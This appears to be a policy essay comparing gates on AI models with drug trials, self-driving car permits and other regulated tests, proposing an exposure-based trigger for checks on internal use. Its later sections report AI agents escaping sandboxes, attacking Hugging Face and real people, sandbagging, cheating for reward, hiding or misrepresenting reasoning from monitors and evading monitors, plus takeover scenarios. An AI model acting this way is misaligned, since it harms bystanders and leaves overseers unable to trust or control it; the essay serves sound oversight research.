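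*Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry conference 2022* reports that phase 1 drug trials originally needed no regulatory or ethical approval because nobody regarded them as treatment. The UK began regulating them only in May 2004, and less than two years later one of the newly regulated trials went badly wrong.

### The TGN1412 trial

The German company TeGenero hoped to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease with TGN1412, an antibody that stimulated the immune system. The drug's first human trial took place on 13 March 2006 at a private research unit on the site of Northwick Park Hospital in London. Of the eight healthy men who took part, six received the drug and two a placebo.

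*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by doctors who later treated the men, reports that the infusions began ten minutes apart. Severe headaches started 50 to 90 minutes after a dose, by which time staff had dosed most of the group. All six men who received the drug had a cytokine storm, a violent release of the proteins that immune cells use as signals. Their lungs and kidneys began to fail, and within 16 hours all six were in intensive care or on their way there. They all survived, but one was left with dead tissue on his fingers and all his toes.

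The trial had passed both of the checks it needed. The British medicines regulator approved it in January, and an ethics committee confirmed its approval in February. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) shows that an immunologist writing on TeGenero's notepaper had told the ethics committee that the risk of a cytokine reaction was low but that nobody could completely exclude it. The committee asked about the volunteers' pay and found their information sheet too technical, but neither it nor the regulator's medical assessor questioned the short gaps between doses.

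TeGenero had met the regulatory requirements, but an expert group appointed by the British government concluded that the tests before the trial "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans", according to ScienceBusiness' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* (2007). The volunteers' dose was about 500 times smaller than the one in the animal studies, according to Brown (2018), in *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*. It was still close to the dose that stimulates the human immune system most. Later research suggested that the animal tests were misleading because some human immune cells carry the drug's target, but the matching monkey cells don't.

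A small trial with two approvals gravely injured everyone who took the drug. Waiting a few hours after the first dose before dosing the next man would probably have limited the harm to one person, even if the reviewers had missed every other problem.

The European Medicines Agency issued a guideline on first human trials in 2007 as a direct result. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* adds that the agency revised it after a volunteer died in a trial in Rennes, France, in 2016, so the first version had not been enough. Under the revised version, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), researchers should normally:

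1. start healthy volunteers on a dose below the one they expect to be pharmacologically active, taking account of how far they trust the animal results;
2. give the drug to one person in a group first, perhaps with one other person on placebo;
3. wait long enough to see a reaction, then review the data before dosing the rest of the group;
4. move to a higher dose or the next part of the trial only by criteria they set in advance.

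Researchers can depart from this order if they justify it scientifically, but the agency says they should not compromise safety to get data faster or for logistical reasons. TGN1412 returned to human trials under another name, at a starting dose 1,000 times lower, and Brown reports that no volunteer had the dangerous reaction. The stricter approach slowed the drug's development but did not end it.

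### Self-driving cars

A drug trial mainly endangers people who have agreed to take part, while a self-driving car on a public road also endangers other drivers and pedestrians who have not agreed. In this respect, an AI agent that can write to strangers or break into their systems is more like the self-driving car.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has regulated tests of self-driving cars on public roads since 2014. Under rules that took effect in 2018, it issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without a driver, and deployment. A company needed the deployment permit before it could let members of the public operate the car, sell the car, or charge for rides.

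To test with a driver, a company had to train its drivers, show that it could pay $5 million in damages and try the car under controlled conditions first. To test without one, it also needed a remote link to the car and a plan for dealing with the police. To deploy the car, it also had to submit a summary of its test results. The DMV decided whether to grant each permit but relied heavily on what the company certified about its own car.

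Uber disputed the first of these triggers in December 2016, when it put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a testing permit. It argued that the cars were not legally autonomous because a person had to monitor them. The DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which had no comparable permit.

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the manufacturer's built-in emergency braking for times when Uber's system was driving.

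The safety driver was supposed to make up for these weaknesses but was looking at a phone. The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of its drivers and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had earlier cut the staff in each car from two people to one. People who watch a mostly reliable machine tend to stop paying attention, as Anthropic found when its testers approved most of the dangerous commands it showed them. A trial that depends on a human monitor therefore needs evidence that the monitor will notice a fault.

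In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of one of the driverless taxis that another company, Cruise, was already running there. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

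The DMV left Cruise's third permit in place, so the company could still test with safety drivers. Because California had a separate permit for each stage, the DMV could send Cruise back to an earlier one without banning its work altogether. It acted three weeks after the crash, and only after someone had been injured. According to the DMV, Cruise had also not been fully open about what happened, so even with staged permits, the regulator still depended on the company for information.

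### Experimental aircraft

A manufacturer needs permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it flies a new kind of aircraft, even if it never sells one. An ordinary certificate of airworthiness confirms that an aircraft matches an approved design and is safe to operate. A new design has no approval yet, so the manufacturer applies for an experimental certificate instead.

The manufacturer tells the FAA the flights' purpose, location, and approximate number or duration. The FAA can also ask for any other information it needs to protect the public. As Stix and colleagues explain, the aircraft may fly only for that purpose, inside the agreed area and away from densely populated places. Federal rules generally forbid the operator to carry passengers for payment, and the operator must tell everyone on board that the aircraft is experimental.

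The FAA does not need to know exactly how the aircraft will perform, because the flight limits keep it away from most people if it fails. The pilot, who bears most of the risk, has agreed to it. A sandbox is meant to give similar protection in an AI test, but an AI agent, unlike an aircraft, may look for a way out. OpenAI's agents found and used flaws in the package store that was supposed to contain them.

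### Pathogens, reactors and new chemicals

In some fields, regulation starts before anyone tries out a product. An American laboratory must register with the Department of Health and Human Services before it may possess certain dangerous pathogens, such as the Ebola virus. It must submit plans for security, biological safety and incident response, and the Attorney General carries out a security risk assessment. Registration therefore comes before any accident or theft that could harm people far from the laboratory. A similar rule for AI would cover a model's weights as soon as they existed, so it would address theft much better than a check at release.

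Regulation of nuclear reactors starts even earlier. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve a reactor's construction, based on a preliminary safety analysis, and must normally license its operation later, based on a final analysis and a physical security plan. Stix and colleagues note that reactors built for research and testing face largely the same rules as commercial ones. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, has research exclusions that a developer could invoke for much of its internal work.

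The American rules on new chemicals allow something close to a limited pilot. A manufacturer can supply a new substance to a few customers to see how it sells, but must first persuade the Environmental Protection Agency that this "test marketing" poses no unreasonable risk. It has to state how long the trial will last and how the trial differs from both research and full commercial production. It must also state the maximum number of people who will receive the substance and, separately, the maximum number who may be exposed to it. When AI developers announce a number for a pilot, it is usually only the number of people who will receive the system.

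Stix and colleagues consider pathogens and chemicals better comparisons for AI than aircraft or test reactors, because the harm can spread widely and is hard to undo. Their comparison is convincing for stolen model weights or help with a biological weapon. For an agent that deletes a company's database, a self-driving test car is probably the better comparison, since the harm is sudden and falls on a particular bystander.

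| Trial | Trigger | Main evidence | Who decides | Who bears most of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug, US | First human dose | Animal and laboratory results, trial plan | FDA and a review board | Volunteers who have consented |
| Self-driving car, California | First test on a public road | Controlled tests, trained drivers, proof of funds | DMV | Safety drivers and other road users |
| Driverless car service, California | Public use or sale | Test results, safety certifications | DMV, and another state agency for taxi services | Passengers and other road users |
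| Experimental aircraft, US | First flight | Purpose, area and number or length of flights | FAA | The crew |
| Dangerous pathogen, US | Possession | Security, safety and incident plans | Department of Health and Human Services | Laboratory staff and the public |
| Test reactor, US | Construction, then operation | Safety analyses, security plan | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Reactor staff and people nearby |
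| Test marketing of a chemical, US | First supply to test customers | Existing health and environmental data | Environmental Protection Agency | Customers and others exposed |

### Differences between AI models and these products

**Developers can copy software quickly.** A drug company has to manufacture every dose, so a limit of 80 participants keeps a trial small. An AI developer can start thousands of copies of a model in an afternoon, as OpenAI did in a cyber test with hardly any human users. The copies also share the same faults. The six men who received TGN1412, ten minutes apart, all reacted in much the same way, and thousands of agents facing the same situation could fail simultaneously. Limits on participants therefore transfer badly to AI, though the practice of starting with one and waiting before adding more transfers quite well. Although a doctor can't take back an infusion,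 a developer can stop every copy it hosts at once.

**Nobody can fully specify a model's abilities in advance.** An application for a drug trial names a substance, a dose and usually a disease, and a self-driving car only drives. A general-purpose model has no such description, so its developer has to test it after training to find out what it can do, and may miss something. Officials can't list dangerous models by name before they exist, as they can with known pathogens. The model may also change during the trial. A drug in phase 3 is normally the same substance that volunteers took in phase 1, while an AI developer's staff may work with successive snapshots of a model. These differences are only in degree, however, since the reviewers of the drug TGN1412 had a precise description of it and still misjudged its effects.

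**Internal use of AI speeds up AI development.** A new model can write code and run experiments for the next one, whereas an experimental aircraft does not help to design its successor. A delay before internal use therefore sets an AI developer back by more than the lost working time, because a competitor that does not wait may get further ahead. A review as slow as drug trials, whose three phases commonly take years, could also finish after the model has become obsolete. A 30-day review before internal use would have been possible for Mythos Preview, but long compared with the six weeks between its first internal use and its announcement. Regulators could save time by approving a developer's security and monitoring once, much as they register a laboratory, and then reviewing only what is new about each model.

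## How a trigger based on exposure would work

If regulators approve a developer's general precautions once and then review only what is new about each model, they need a rule for what counts as new that doesn't depend on the release's name, which the developer chooses. Under an exposure trigger, the developer would run a check before any change that gave a model more opportunity to cause harm than its last check had covered. Larger increases would need more thorough checks. Approval might take an hour for giving a model read access to a test database, and weeks for letting thousands of agents edit the code that trains the next model.

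### Seven measures of exposure

**Capability** is what the model can do with good tools and enough computing power. Developers already test for dangerous abilities, and Delaney and colleagues would add evidence from real work, such as the share of software tasks in the company's own code that the model can complete. A developer could keep test results low by using poor tools or allowing too little time, and the model could lower them by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in its 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview. Both problems make a model look weaker than it is, so an unclear result should lead to a fuller check.

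**Permissions** are easier to measure, because administrators can list every system that a model's accounts can reach. Stix and colleagues separate permission to read information, to write code or other new material, and to execute actions. But an agent with narrow permissions may work through an employee's account or, as Kwon and Casper point out, call on other AI systems. On paper, the agents in OpenAI's cyber tests had no direct internet access. The list therefore has to include indirect routes, and someone has to test whether they work.

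A developer can measure **autonomy** by how long an agent works between human decisions, or by how much of its code goes into live systems without human review. The developer could easily game both measures by adding a person who approves everything. Planting dangerous requests among ordinary ones, as Anthropic did in its study of coding agents, shows whether that person checks requests before approving them.

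The **number of runs** can be a misleading measure of exposure, even if it looks like the simplest, because one run can last a minute or a day and may start a hundred helper agents. A developer could also lower the count by making each run longer. Total actions or total computing power would be harder to disguise.

The developer records **removed safeguards** by comparing each internal version with the one it sells and counting the people who can use the less guarded version. The comparison is wrong if a filter appears in the settings but doesn't run, as happened for eleven months with Anthropic's contractors. Sending known harmful requests at random times would reveal the fault.

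**People who have not consented** include anyone the agent can write to and anyone whose data or systems it can change. A developer could lower the count by treating a clause in its terms of service as consent, or an employer's agreement as consent from all its staff. A stricter count would exclude only people who had personally agreed to the trial.

The best way to measure **reversibility** is a drill in which staff stage a failure and time how long they take to undo it. A developer could get a misleadingly short time by choosing an easy failure, or by restoring from a backup that a real agent could have deleted. Some harms, such as the theft of a model's weights, need no drill because nobody can undo them.

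Combining all seven into one score would hide too much, since a low number of runs could cancel out access to the weights. It would be safer to keep the values separate and require a new check before any of these changes:

- Staff start using a model that is clearly more capable than the last one they checked, or that tests cannot show to be similar.
- The model gains a permission from a short list, such as access to weights, other models' training, security systems, payments or strangers.
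- Staff remove a safeguard or a human approval that the last check relied on.
- The expected harm from ordinary failures doubles.

### A simple estimate of harm

A developer can estimate the harm from ordinary failures by multiplying four numbers:

*expected harm = runs × chance of a harmful action per run × share not caught in time × average damage*

All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Per month | Public chatbot | Browser agent with 1,000 users | Internal agent fleet |
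|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of a harmful action per run | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harmful actions | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Share not caught in time | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Average damage | $1,000 | $500 | $100,000 |
| **Expected harm** | **$500,000** | **$10,000** | **$1,000,000** |

In this example, the internal fleet's expected harm is twice the chatbot's, even though the fleet has a thousandth of the runs and much better monitoring. This is mainly because each run is more likely to go wrong, since an agent takes actions as well as giving answers, and because each uncaught mistake does more damage, since the fleet works on the systems that train and protect other models. If engineers kept the fleet away from those systems and average damage fell to $1,000, its expected harm would fall to $10,000, the same as the browser pilot's.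 If the fleet kept its access but monitoring caught 99% of harmful actions instead of 90%, its expected harm would fall to $100,000.

The number of users matters only because it affects the number of runs. Limiting users is an effective control for the browser agent, because with 100,000 users and the same rates, the pilot's expected harm would be as high as the fleet's. A limit on staff would do little for the fleet, since one engineer can start thousands of runs.

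Developers can replace some of the invented inputs with real data. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests. That is fewer than one alert in 10,000 runs, so the invented rate for the fleet may be too high. But an alert doesn't necessarily mean a harmful action occurred, and the monitor may have missed some harmful actions. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, which is encouraging, but the number of cases that both missed is unknown.

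### Rare catastrophes

The formula works badly for very unlikely, extremely damaging events. None of OpenAI's real conversations triggered the highest alert, which is for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims. But if an event never happens in *n* independent trials, its probability could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If OpenAI monitored 20 million runs, for example, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 6.7 million.

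At the upper figure, a hypothetical fleet with a million runs a month would have up to 0.15 such events a month. If each one cost $10 billion, the expected harm would be up to $1.5 billion a month, or 1,500 times the total in the table. To lower that limit to $1 million a month, the company would need 30 billion runs without such an event, which would take the fleet 2,500 years.

Even this calculation is too optimistic, because runs by copies of the same model are not independent. If one run finds a way to evade the monitor, the same method may work in every run. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which an estimate that treated runs as independent would not have predicted. Switching to a new model also makes the record of earlier runs less relevant.

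The short list of permissions is meant for these cases. An agent that can corrupt its successor's training data should get a full check first, even if the estimated chance that it will is tiny, because nobody has enough evidence to trust the estimate.

### One model from first checkpoint to general release

The following timeline shows when each kind of trigger would apply to a hypothetical model in 2027. Its developer is a large Californian company that plans to release the model in Europe and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. For comparison, the company follows both Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. In the company's tests, the model reaches High on OpenAI's scale but not Critical.

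| Date and event | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's policy | SB 53 | EU Act and Code | Exposure trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January: first useful checkpoint | None | None | Security for the weights | Notice to the Commission already due | Security check |
| 25 January: cyber tests without filters | None | Safeguards or a halt, if Critical | Report of any serious incident | Risk assessment | Check that the test is contained |
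| 8 February: 20 researchers, read access only | None, unless significantly riskier | None | Next three-monthly summary | Risk assessment continues | Short check |
| 1 March: 2,000 agents run experiments and edit training code | Analysis within 30 days of a determination | Safeguards against misalignment first | Review first, if use is "extensive" | Risk assessment continues | Full check first |
| 29 March: agents' code goes live without human review | Mention in a later Risk Report, if noteworthy | Safeguards must still be sufficient | Next summary | Update, if it undermines the safety case | New check first |
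| 19 April: 12 partners, one in Germany | None | Safeguards against misuse first | Transparency report | Full duties for models | Misuse check first |
| 14 June: general release | Coverage in the next Risk Report | Safeguards must still be sufficient | New report, if substantially modified | Full duties continue | New check for the larger scale |

The largest differences come in March. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) would require a public analysis of the fleet if the company decided that the model was significantly riskier than earlier ones. If it decided this on 15 March, the analysis would be due on 14 April, 44 days after the agents started work and 16 days after they stopped needing human review. Anthropic's separate 14-day wait could help a little. If training had ended on 22 February, the wait would have kept the agents off capability research until 8 March.

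OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does better on 1 March because it requires safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model rated High. A slightly weaker model could fall below that rating and start the same work without those safeguards. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage, with sandboxes for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse at scale for external use. The change on 29 March happens entirely within internal use, so a system organised by stage could miss it.

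SB 53 requires no public report on the model until 19 April, 98 days after the first useful checkpoint. Until then, much depends on how the developer interprets the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU's Code, applies its risk process to models the company has released and only "in some cases" to internal ones. If the invented company had no plans for Europe, most of the entries under EU law would also disappear.

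The exposure trigger would require seven checks in five months, but not all of them would be full reviews. On 8 February, for example, the developer would mainly confirm that the researchers' accounts were read-only.

### New checks and small changes

A check on 1 March is weak evidence about a fleet of agents in May if their permissions or autonomy have grown since. OpenAI's existing tests missed faults in its long-running model, so before doubling the time an agent may work alone, a developer should test it over the longer period.

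Small changes are harder to handle. If a rule requires a new check when the number of systems an agent can change rises by 10% in a week, a team that adds 5% a week never triggers it, even though the number doubles within 15 weeks. As with Kwon and Casper's hypothetical system, growth has to be measured from the last version that passed a full check, and staff should not be able to reset that baseline with a quick check.

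The developer also has to add up exposure across variants of a system. Kwon and Casper observe that staff can split one assessed system into several variants that then develop separately. Ten variants with a tenth of the runs each might all stay below a limit that the original would have crossed. A team that knows a check is due when exposure doubles may also stop at 1.9 times the baseline. A check on a fixed date, whatever has changed, would limit how long the team could stay at that level without one.

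### Proposals for checks and reports on internal use

Stix and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers test a model before their staff use it. The tests would look for scheming and for the ability to evade the company's controls. If a result crossed a danger level set in advance, which they call a tripwire, the company would have to restrict the model or decide not to use it. The process would run as follows:

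1. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff runs the tests, applies the restrictions and writes a report.
2. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board reads the report and decides whether staff may use the model.
3. If the board agrees, it writes a policy on who may use the model and for what. Security researchers might get full access, and sales staff little or none.
4. The board reviews use, possibly every day, and audits permissions, especially after a near miss.

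Stix and colleagues also suggest access that expires and a limit on how much critical code a model may write by itself. Staff and selected government agencies would receive a system card before internal use began. For the most serious risks, the developer and the government would prepare a joint emergency plan.

This is a real safety gate because the board can refuse. It would also come early enough for the invented model, because the board would have to decide before 8 February. The weak point is the board's independence. Stix and colleagues prefer outside experts, and possibly government officials for the most capable models, but acknowledge that a company may be able to overrule or disband an outside board. They also note that a scheming model could deliberately fail other safety tests, so the process depends on detecting scheming first.

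Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, concentrate on reports to regulators. A developer would ask three questions:

1. **Is the system riskier than any the developer has released?** It may be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have had training that makes misalignment harder to rule out.
2. **Has something undermined the last safety case?** A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. If the model's means, motive or opportunity has increased, or a serious unforeseen incident has occurred, the developer sends an update within 14 days.
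3. **Have three months passed since the last report?** If so, the developer sends another, in case many small changes have added up.

The reports would cover much of what an exposure trigger needs to measure, including permissions, the number of people with access at each level, and the share of known bad behaviour that monitors catch. Developers would also have to present the best arguments against their own conclusions. They would send regulators the details of their defences against insiders in a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use those details. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar range of disclosures, covering capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

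For the invented model, the 14-day limit would require an update on the fleet by 15 March, a month before Anthropic's analysis, but by then the agents could already have been editing training code for two weeks. The first question's three examples of a riskier system also do not include wider permissions, although Delaney and colleagues count expanded access when they define internal use. A developer could therefore give a publicly released model access to its training systems and argue that the model itself was no riskier than before.

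The standard for an acceptable safety case is also debatable. Delaney and colleagues ask whether internal use adds meaningfully to the risk from AI systems that are already public. This test focuses on new risk, but it becomes easier to pass as public models become more dangerous.

OpenAI has suggested starting earlier than either proposal would. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. For the invented model, that could mean a review before the first useful checkpoint existed. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of ability makes an AI model harder to predict than an aircraft or a reactor.

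## Arguments for and against gates before public release

OpenAI's suggestion would make developers justify a training run before a useful model exists, while most current duties start when outsiders get access. Many researchers, companies and legislators want a check somewhere between these points. They disagree about which stage most needs a gate, and some would require developers to report on their models but not to wait for permission before proceeding.

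### Four positions

A gate at public release has a trigger everyone can see. Release also brings the largest increase in the number of strangers with access, and evaluators can test the finished model together with the filters customers will get. In his essay for METR, Chan accepted that tests at this stage can prevent many harms, including cybercrime through a developer's API. He thought a system centred on release would make sense if most of the danger came from malicious users or mass adoption. The MONITOR Act would create such a gate. Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the Trump administration has already improvised one by holding back GPT-5.6 and taking Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. Amodei writes that Anthropic has long argued for mandatory risk assessments of commercially released models.

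Others want a gate before internal use, when a model first gets wide permissions and no customer depends on it yet. The board that Stix and colleagues proposed would be such a gate. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block internal training and deployment, as well as releases, if they pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports this power. He expects disputes over its use because the science of risk assessment is still weak, but he prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a simpler rule, under which companies could use a model for AI research only some months after it finished training, perhaps nine.

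A gate during training acts earliest and can keep a dangerous model from being built, so that nobody can steal or misuse it. Chan advised developers to forecast the abilities of future models and avoid building any that their safeguards couldn't handle. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that frontier developers test for dangerous abilities and coordinate a pause each time a model fails. Many developers have accepted part of this in principle. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano would pause without waiting for a model to reach a threshold. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause until alignment and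 security are much better.

Delaney and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues focus on reports. Nobody yet knows how much risk should stop a model, so an early gate could easily block harmless work or approve dangerous work. A report takes less time and gives outsiders evidence they can act on. Disclosure can also protect people by itself. In Chan's example, people who know that an unreleased model can make photorealistic pictures of any scene can be suspicious of a shocking photograph they might otherwise believe. He also acknowledged that secrecy gives a model some protection, so a very detailed report could help an attacker.

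### Reasons to act before release

A thief, an employee or the model itself can do harm before any release. In 2026, models under test broke into the systems of several real organisations, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four of these break-ins. Developers also need to have security ready early. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers be able to stop both people and AI systems from stealing critical software once rapid autonomous improvement becomes possible.

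Early gates would also address Kwon and Casper's point that internal models shape later public ones. The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* describes this as a loop. A company uses a model internally to help develop a more capable one, then releases the new model and also uses it for the next round of research. If a later model can seize power, its aims will depend on the earlier model that did the research. A gate at the later model's release might therefore come after the important damage is done.

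The group illustrates this with its fictional scenario *AI 2027*. In late 2027, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders are deferring to Agent-5, but the catastrophe does not happen until 2030. The scenario explains the argument but does not show that such an outcome is likely. An internal model could pass on its faults only if the developer's staff missed them in the code, data and test results it produced. However, staff are checking less of that work as models do more of it.

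Pressure to release a model also grows once it is in use, because staff know how useful it is and competitors may be about to launch something similar. *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that a very capable misaligned model might appear safe, or outmanoeuvre people in the argument over its release. The record with current models is mixed. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview after weeks of internal use, but released Fable 5 a week after writing that it knew of no developer with good enough safeguards. OpenAI had Astra running dots within a month of rating it Critical.

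### The gap between public and internal models

*Beware delaying public deployment*, written about four months after Anthropic's staff first received Mythos Preview, tentatively concludes that developers and governments shouldn't delay a public release unless they also slow development and internal use. Otherwise the delay lets companies get further ahead of everyone else.

A large gap between internal and public models causes several problems. Society has less time to understand and react to new abilities, and a few people control the most powerful models. Outsiders also can't use the new models for safety research, or to help people reason and coordinate better. A limited release to partners avoids some of these problems, but the author thinks most of them remain.

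The author accepts that public release also has drawbacks. Perhaps the biggest is that competitors can use a released model to speed up their own research or train their models on its answers. Delaying release probably reduces catastrophic misuse in the near term. The effect over one to five years is less clear, because gradual releases show society what the models can do and let more people build defences. Biological weapons may be harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but it is easier to train a model to refuse help with them without obstructing defenders. The author also considers keeping public models well behind internal ones, which would give defenders the longest possible head start. This policy would be expensive and require discipline, and a sudden jump in the abilities of public models could then catch society unprepared.

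Some of this reasoning quickly became outdated. The author feared that making developers liable for substantial harm would delay releases without affecting internal use, because internal use doesn't cause direct harm. Weeks later, OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, and California sued over conduct in training and testing. A developer can evidently face liability before release, although only after the damage has happened.

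Whether a gate on internal use avoids the problem depends on whether the release date changes. If a company finishes training a model on 1 March, lets its researchers use it immediately and releases it on 12 April, the public gets access six weeks after the researchers.

- If a new check at release takes 30 days, the public gets the model on 12 May and the gap grows to 72 days.
- If the law instead bars the model from AI research for 60 days and the release date stays the same, the public gets the model 18 days before the company's researchers can use it for that purpose.
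- If the company responds by giving its researchers their usual six weeks with the model before releasing it, the release moves to 11 June and the gap is six weeks again.

A gate on internal research can therefore narrow the gap, but only if the company doesn't move its whole schedule. Even then, the company could be training a better model in the meantime. Thieves would want that model, but it could not speed up the company's research until it passed the gate.

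For models nearly or fully able to automate AI research, the AI Futures Project would prefer companies to release them publicly before using them for that research. This would remove the gap between research use and public release, but it conflicts with a good reason for starting with staff, who find faults that tests miss. The author suggests starting with internal work where less is at stake than in AI research. That seems sensible for misalignment but does less about misuse, because under a strict release-first rule, a company could never use a model for research if it was too dangerous to release. The author notes that a model with unacceptable risks in use might also be too dangerous to train.

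### The debate over internal-only models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

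According to the sources, more capable models are better at cheating to raise their scores in reinforcement learning, including by getting around safeguards. They said the most advanced models have also hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or given them a misleading version of it. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, in which case outsiders might get the benefits through products for business, science or mathematics.

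An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and mentioned its pretraining delay.

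The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of the thousands of people who work at these companies. But the account fits the incidents that both companies have disclosed. In its reply, Anthropic also identified the weakness of the internal-only proposal, which is that it would protect the public from misuse by customers but leave the model with the staff and systems where it has the widest permissions. The proposal would also make the gap between public and internal models permanent. It is easier to defend if the company also restricts internal use, for example by barring the model from AI research.

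### Unreliable tests, and models that recognise them

Critics of early gates say that early tests are unreliable. A model may gain abilities later in training, and evaluators may not yet have the tools to bring out what it can already do. Evaluators can partly allow for this by counting unclear results against the model. They can also check security and permissions without predicting the model's character.

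That reply doesn't help when the decision depends on how the model will behave. A gate uses behaviour in tests to predict behaviour after release, so it works badly if the model can tell tests from real use. As an invented example, suppose a model acts harmfully in 10% of real tasks and of tests it doesn't recognise, but in only 1% of tests it recognises. If it recognises 90% of tests, evaluators would see harmful behaviour in about 1.9% of them, roughly a fifth of the real rate. A later gate has this problem too, because the finished model is usually better at recognising tests than an early checkpoint.

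In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes the experiments. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

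AISI also measured how much models can do without writing down their reasoning, since monitors often rely on reading it. Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. OpenAI separately found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

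In another experiment, AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in roughly 16% of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor still caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI considers monitoring useful but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

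A model that suspects a test won't necessarily behave differently. The evidence on this is mixed:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task, telling the model that the task measured agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed. This was a quick experiment on a single task designed to tempt models into cheating.
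- cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse.
- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct or incorrect purpose of the test changed its results substantially, in opposite directions.
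- Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined the model's attack on real people during AISI's July cyber exercise. In simulated repeats, it often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

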